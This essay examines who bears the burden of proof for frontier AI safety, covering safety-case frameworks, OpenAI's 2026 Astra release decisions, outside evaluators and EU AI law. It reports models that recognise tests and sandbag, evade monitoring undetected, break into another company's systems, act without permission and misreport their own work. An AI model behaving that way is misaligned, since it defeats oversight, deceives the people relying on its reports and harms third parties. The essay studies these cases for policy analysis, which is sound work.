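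*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might build a safety case. The developer first defines the system and its setting, then lists specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers, in place of the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service. It then divides the system into parts, such as a model and the software that checks its outputs, and estimates the risk from each part alone. Finally, it looks for harm that could arise when the parts interact.

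Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm but claims that safeguards such as monitoring would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even if it could do great damage. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved at least as credible as human experts. The researchers expect developers to start with inability arguments and move through the other types in this order as models become more powerful.

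Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) described the debate about safety cases for frontier models as still "nascent". Whoever writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides.

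### Who sets the threshold

Published examples of acceptable risk differ widely. Clymer and colleagues, who count thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, mention a 0.1% chance of one over the period for which a developer has permission to run the system. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million a year. If the permission lasts a year, the second threshold is 10,000 times stricter. Both figures are only illustrations, but a model could easily meet the first threshold and fail the second.

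A developer that chooses its own threshold has an interest in a lenient one. The "affirmative safety" proposal by Wasil and colleagues would leave the thresholds to regulators. Their examples allow a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 100,000 each for a cyberattack that threatens national security and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. It is hard to see why extinction should have the same threshold as a cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, and the cut-off *B*/(*B* + *L*) from the release example also falls as the loss *L* grows. Wasil and colleagues offer their numbers to show the form of the rule and don't defend them, but a regulator would have to defend the thresholds it set.

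Developers could submit evidence about the model's training and their own safety culture and emergency plans, as well as tests of the model and its internals. One proposed test of the developer's understanding uses perhaps 100 models that all give the same outputs, but an unknown number of them have learned to ignore instructions when the evaluator seems inattentive. The developer must identify these by examining the models' internals. The test is demanding because good behaviour under observation may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere, which is also a problem for the simplest safety argument.

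### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team, testers who act as attackers, to list ways the model could cause the harm. The testers then design proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the full plans. The developer trains the model to do these tasks, because without that training it might fail despite having the underlying ability. If the model still fails, the developer has some evidence that the danger is absent.

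Suppose the model attempts such tasks in 3,000 independent trials and never succeeds. If its true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make that chance smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A drug company could say the same about the rate of a particular injury after treating 3,000 patients without seeing it. But a popular model may be used a billion times, and a success rate of 0.1% would then mean a million successes.

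How alarming this is depends on how many of those uses could lead to the harm in question. Every use could if the worry is that the model will take a harmful action on its own initiative, but only criminals' attempts matter if the worry is misuse. If one use in a million were malicious, a billion uses would include 1,000 attempts, and at a rate of 0.1%, about one would succeed. One success might be tolerable for a stolen password but not for an attack on a power grid.

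| Trials without a success | Highest success rate that fits, at 95% confidence | Average successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate | Average successes in a billion attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 1 |

The table assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but often neither is true. A developer might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 tasks 100 times each. Even if the 30 tasks were a random sample of all the relevant ones, a clean record would not rule out that the model could do nearly 10% of the others.

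Real users also try things that testers don't. Clymer and colleagues point out that users collectively may put far more effort than any team of evaluators into jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Users may also connect the model to other software that makes it more capable, or come across a rare input that the evaluators didn't test. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and concluded that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment.

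Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that some models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and cited experts who expected more powerful systems to be better at it. By September 2026 OpenAI was advising developers to track this ability and to set limits beyond which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends, or deliberately fail a task it can do. More trials of the same kind would not help, because a model that deliberately failed all 3,000 would also fail the next 3,000, and the 0.1% bound would apply only to its behaviour in tests.

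### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level.

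On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement as preliminary. They did not establish that Astra had reached that level, but OpenAI treated the inconclusive results as a reason to restrict the model. It paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required.

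OpenAI was already cautious because its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. It had since stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were using smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as their developers intend, and the lack of such evidence was again a reason to wait.

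OpenAI applied the same principle to alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the model is misbehaving. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, and every false alarm that staff cannot clear in time also stops useful work.

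OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument and had to rely on control and trustworthiness.

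To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Despite this large improvement, refusals alone would not be enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added software to detect abuse and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first.

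OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In one set of tests, it gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement omitted the number of tests, so outsiders could not work out how low Astra's true rate was likely to be. If Astra ignored the targets in all of 30 tests, the true rate could still be nearly 10%; with 3,000 tests, it could still be 0.1%. The result is also convincing only if Astra did not recognise the targets as traps.

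More reassuring evidence came from a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, which resembles ordinary work more closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of this evidence shows only that Astra behaves better than the previous model. Astra is also better at attacking computers, so its misbehaviour could do more damage. If it misbehaved half as often but each incident were three times as harmful, the expected harm would rise by half.

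OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no probability for the remaining risk. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The same day, it disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in adversarial tests the model could sometimes underperform or evade monitoring without detection. OpenAI said that testers had mostly instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that in other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

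That reply is a trustworthiness argument. A control argument has to assume that the model will use its best available strategy against the safeguards, and Astra's monitors were not reliable enough under that assumption. OpenAI had other controls, such as isolating the model from sensitive systems, but its case depended heavily on evidence that Astra would not try to evade them. Uncertainty about what Astra could do had delayed it in August, but uncertainty about whether the monitors would always catch it did not delay it in September.

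OpenAI made both decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may review such judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but it kept the final decision for itself. The public had no part in the decision and learned of it from announcements. These included a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

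### GPT-6.1 Astra and the call for safety cases

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

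The evidence in this case was unfavourable rather than inconclusive, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table from the release example, where the decision is to withhold the model regardless of who bears the burden of proof. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to shelve the model as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI gave up less by shelving it than by shelving a model customers wanted. The decision is evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

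OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, asks for more than this from the company and other developers. It argues that they should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

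A developer following these guidelines would appoint someone from another team to write a dissent, and the team running the training would have to answer it. This dissent resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, although its author would still be an employee. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the safety case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. If an urgent alarm went unanswered for too long, training would stop automatically. Thezvi welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and doubted that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

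The guidelines covered only training by reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry that approval at the point of sale might come too late, but the reviewers still worked for the developer. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that AI companies needed the layered protections of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He objected to the company's pace and culture, which a new document would not necessarily change.

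Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. To measure capability, OpenAI favoured combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist conceded that these scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

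OpenAI also wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. In another post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it said any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement should depend on "informed democratic choices". These statements go much further than the company's practice with Astra, which gave the public no choice to make.

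### Pledges to pause and pledges to admit outsiders

A company can also withdraw a burden of proof that it has imposed on itself, whereas a drug company cannot change the burden imposed by the 1962 amendments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge would have required Anthropic to stop if it could not show adequate safety, but after removing it the company was free to decide each time whether to stop.

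Competition makes such promises hard to keep. OpenAI complained that it had borne the burden of pausing training without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. A company that waits for better evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer if the less careful company releases a similar model anyway. But a company can pause without having pledged to. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incidents.

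In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company made a different kind of promise, to let independent evaluators work inside it with access like that of its employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. A company can't easily publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators with deep access can examine this material and share their conclusions with the public.

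Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could object to in public. Another evaluator, SecureBio, had a narrower task and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and both chose their own evaluators.

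In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the work but argued that it fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research, for example, would have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It could publish its methods and conclusions, but it could not use what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently. Transluce had six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and could not publish results on models that OpenAI used only internally. None of the four projects would check whether OpenAI kept to its own safety commitments.

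The negotiations took place during a dispute over information. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni insisted that they had acted within the company's norms and urged it not to use their dismissal as a reason to limit outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. The dispute could still discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, who depend on such conversations to learn what the documents leave out.

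Outside evaluators can make a developer's evidence much more credible because they can catch a test that is too easy or an argument that depends on a doubtful assumption. But under these agreements they can only publish what they find, and the developer still decides whether its evidence is strong enough and whether to release the model.

### Is a demand for proof a ban?

Requiring developers to prove absolute safety would amount to banning frontier models, because no current model could meet that standard. Critics can raise this objection to a burden of proof on developers, but Clymer, Buhl, Wasil and their colleagues propose only risk thresholds above zero.

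The objection applies again when the threshold is very low. No developer can run 3 billion independent, realistic trials, and nobody could show by testing alone that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a disaster. A developer would also need arguments about the model's internals, training and safeguards. Clymer and colleagues reviewed 16 such arguments and found none that was at once practical, strong and likely to keep working for very powerful systems. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. For such systems, a strict numerical threshold might well act as a ban until research improves, and lawmakers who want such a threshold should defend it as a possible ban.

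They could also choose a less exact standard and ask independent reviewers to judge whether the whole argument is convincing. That would leave more room for error, but courts and drug regulators also rely on expert judgement when they can't calculate a probability. Narrowing the release would also reduce what the developer has to prove. A developer that can't show a model is safe for a billion uses by anonymous customers may be able to show it is safe for a few hundred vetted security researchers, whose work it can watch closely. OpenAI took this approach with Astra's most dangerous abilities, and it could widen access later as evidence accumulated.

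OpenAI's own standard did not amount to a ban, since Astra passed it in less than a month, although GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass. It is harder to say whether the standard was strict enough, because OpenAI did not quantify the risk it was accepting and no outsider had the power to overrule OpenAI's judgment.

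## The European Union: duties before release and easier claims after harm

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and document the risks of some AI before they sell it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which took effect in December 2026, makes it easier for people to win compensation when an AI product injures them. Neither law requires companies to get an authority's approval before releasing a frontier model.

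*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Act separates dangers that come from a particular use from those that come from a model's abilities. Software that ranks job applicants is a "high-risk system" because of what employers do with it. The general-purpose model underneath, which the Act treats very differently, may carry "systemic risk" whatever anyone uses it for.

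### What the maker of a high-risk system must show

The Act lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing. It also covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. It must manage the risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give employers clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the company is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

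Before selling the software, the company must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. The 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 43* leaves this assessment to the maker in seven of the eight areas, including employment. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the company checks its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, registers the product in an EU database and starts selling. In the eighth area, biometrics, makers need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied recognised technical standards.

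This check is lighter than REACH, which requires chemical companies to send their safety dossiers to an agency. The software company keeps its file and hands it over if an authority asks. It must then demonstrate that its product complies, so it formally bears the burden of proof, but it may sell the product for years before anyone asks. The Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment works badly and enough notified bodies are available.

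Makers of general-purpose products can also limit what they have to show by choosing which uses to allow. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which a company must exclude high-risk uses consistently from its documentation, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties. A chatbot company could therefore forbid customers to use its product to rank job applicants, and not have to show that the product does this safely. An employer that ignored the ban could become responsible for the maker's duties under Article 25 of the Act, though it would know much less about the model.

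None of these duties applies yet. Hiring software was due to come under them in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that July, postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to assess their products. Companies had a fair complaint, since it is hard to meet a burden of proof before the standard is settled.

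### General-purpose models need no permission

A general-purpose model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has "high impact capabilities". Kierans and colleagues note that the Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument, so the developer bears the burden of proof for showing that the stricter duties should not apply.

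Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these additional duties.

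A developer does not need approval before release, so the legal default is release even when its tests leave the danger unclear. The Commission can step in later by requesting documents, testing the model itself and demanding changes. To demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is much easier to meet than proof of harm, but the burden of meeting it is on the Commission, usually while people are already using the model.

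### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into more specific commitments for companies that choose to sign it. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. For each model it then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they are not, it promises not to proceed until it has reduced them. By the time of release it normally sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining why it went ahead. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning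 would no longer hold.

The result resembles a safety case, and the company withholds the model by default. But the company also sets the risk threshold and decides whether it has met that threshold, much as OpenAI did with Astra. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to read or accept it before the model goes on sale.

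Until official standards exist, a developer that signs the Code can cite its compliance with it as evidence that it is meeting its duties under the Act. A developer that does not sign must show this in some other adequate way. Compliance with the Code is not conclusive proof, and the Commission can still find a signatory in breach of the Act. When setting a fine, however, the Commission can take commitments under the Code into account.

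*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal did not exempt it from the Act's duties.

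### The public's part in writing and enforcing the Code

The Commission opened the drafting to anyone with a relevant interest, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first full meeting in September 2024. They included AI companies, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

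The list of risks changed during drafting. The December draft required signatories to assess large-scale illegal discrimination in every case. The March draft moved it to a list of additional risks that they could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing the law. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly addresses the critics' objection.

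In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the big AI companies had privileged access. Developers attended separate workshops with the experts writing the Code, while most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. Meeting developers separately had a practical reason, because developers knew which tests they could run. But developers also had an interest in making the tests easy, and no campaign groups were at the workshops to object.

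This was consultation by Arnstein's definitions, since the drafters could ignore any comment. The participants also selected themselves, whereas the Commission recruits members of the European Citizens' Panels by lot. Companies had additional power because the Code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. AIDS activists had gained influence over drug trials in a similar way, because researchers needed their cooperation. Civil-society groups lacked this leverage because they were not potential signatories, so walking out would only have removed a critic from the drafting.

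The public has little formal power over enforcement either. Anyone can use the Commission's complaints tool to report certain suspected breaches by the makers or users of AI systems, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model have their own channel for complaints about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously. A member of the public who thinks a frontier developer has ignored a systemic risk has neither option.

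An Advisory Forum brings businesses and civil society together to advise the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum's members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The Forum gives the two sides more equal standing than the Code's workshops did, but it cannot make decisions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

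The duties on developers of new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until someone proved its compliance might hurt more than a fine. Such an order would reverse the default that a system stays in use after release.

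The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models in use. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about transparency and copyright.

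The legal force of the requests is somewhat unclear. Mondaq calls them binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about some AI systems, but for general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply, so ignoring a request would be risky whatever its title.

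The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November it was asking how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, a weakness OpenAI had disclosed in Astra.

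The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not sanctioned either company.

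It may not have the power to do so. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, and Regnier argues that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the lawyers are right, the Act's burden of proof begins only at release, and a developer can run dangerous tests without justifying them to the Commission.

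The Commission also has limited means of checking what developers tell it. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's staff at around 125 and reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Without such checks, developers' reports could have the same gaps as the dossiers that chemical companies filed under REACH.

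### How the Product Liability Directive helps an injured person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) leaves the initial burden of proof on the person claiming compensation, who must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

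The manufacturer has most of the evidence, so the directive gives claimants a right to request it and sets out several presumptions, which are conclusions that a court must draw unless the defendant disproves them. The rules cover products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this from "after 9 December", because the old directive covered products sold before 9 December and a product launched on that day would have come under neither.

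Suppose Eva buys a household robot in 2027. A German company makes it and uses an American developer's general-purpose model to control it. After a software update, the robot knocks her down the stairs while it is carrying laundry, and she breaks her hip. The company says she stepped into the robot's path.

Eva can sue the German company, and also the American developer if its model was defective and made the robot defective. If both are liable, she may be able to recover the full amount from either. The developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU can be liable too, so she need not pursue a claim in the United States.

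She first gives the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and the date of the update. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, perhaps the robot's logs, the tests the company ran before the update and reports of similar accidents. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the robot was defective.

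Eva can obtain the same presumption by showing that the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act could also qualify, but Eva cannot rely on the Act's high-risk duties until they apply, and their start has been delayed. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause falls.

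Eva's case is hardest when the company discloses everything and her expert still cannot tell why the model moved as it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume what she has shown to be likely, and the company has to disprove it. The directive's preamble gives the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity.

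Suppose a court normally requires 90% confidence to find a product defective, and treats anything above 50% as likely. These numbers are illustrative, because European courts rarely express proof as a percentage.

| Court's confidence that the robot was defective | Eva must prove the defect in the ordinary way | Eva can use the presumption for complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Eva fails to show a defect | Eva fails to show a defect |
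| 70% | Eva fails to show a defect | the court presumes a defect unless the company disproves it |
| 95% | Eva shows a defect | Eva shows a defect |

As with the release decision, the burden matters only in the middle row. Of 100 people with claims like the one in that row, about 70 would have had defective robots. All 70 would lose under the ordinary rule. With the presumption they could win, but so could the 30 whose robots were not defective. Lawmakers who adopt such a presumption accept that some manufacturers will pay wrongly so that many more injured people receive compensation.

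The company has other defences, which it must prove. It can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the robot was under its control. This might protect companies whose models behave in ways that no existing test could reveal, although member states may remove the defence for some products. If the company's software update caused the defect, it can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. It also can't exclude liability in its terms of service. A court may still reduce Eva's compensation if she was partly at fault.

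Someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice would have a less certain claim than Eva. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although a reader had injured her skin by following its advice on applying horseradish. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot's advice was only information or the output of defective software.

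Liability can give a company a reason to test before a release, though it cannot stop the release. A company that expects to pay for only one in ten of the injuries it causes has much less reason to prevent them than one that expects to pay for most. The incentive weakens for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. The directive also covers only certain losses suffered by individuals, mainly from death, injury, and damage to private property or data. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it to claim for the July break-in, even if the new rules had already applied.

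### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some cases that product liability leaves out. It dealt with fault-based claims, in which the claimant has to show that someone was careless or broke a legal duty. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims. Kierans and colleagues quote its definition of a duty of care, which covered fundamental rights as well as life and property.

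A job applicant whom hiring software rejects because of her ethnic origin has no physical injury or damaged property, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her. Under the proposed law, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the software. If she had then shown that the developer breached a relevant duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the software's output, and that the output harmed her, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. She would still have had to establish the breach, so this was a much smaller shift in the burden of proof than a presumption that the software was defective.

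The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules were enough, and that companies should not face another law before anyone knew how those worked. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for a European Parliament committee, called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, replied that abandoning it would benefit the big technology companies and leave victims with different rules in each country.

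The dispute resumed after the incidents of 2026. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei, warned of "legislative gaps". Regnier answered that the Commission could enforce the AI Act from the testing phase. Early enforcement may help prevent harm, but fining a developer does not compensate the victim.

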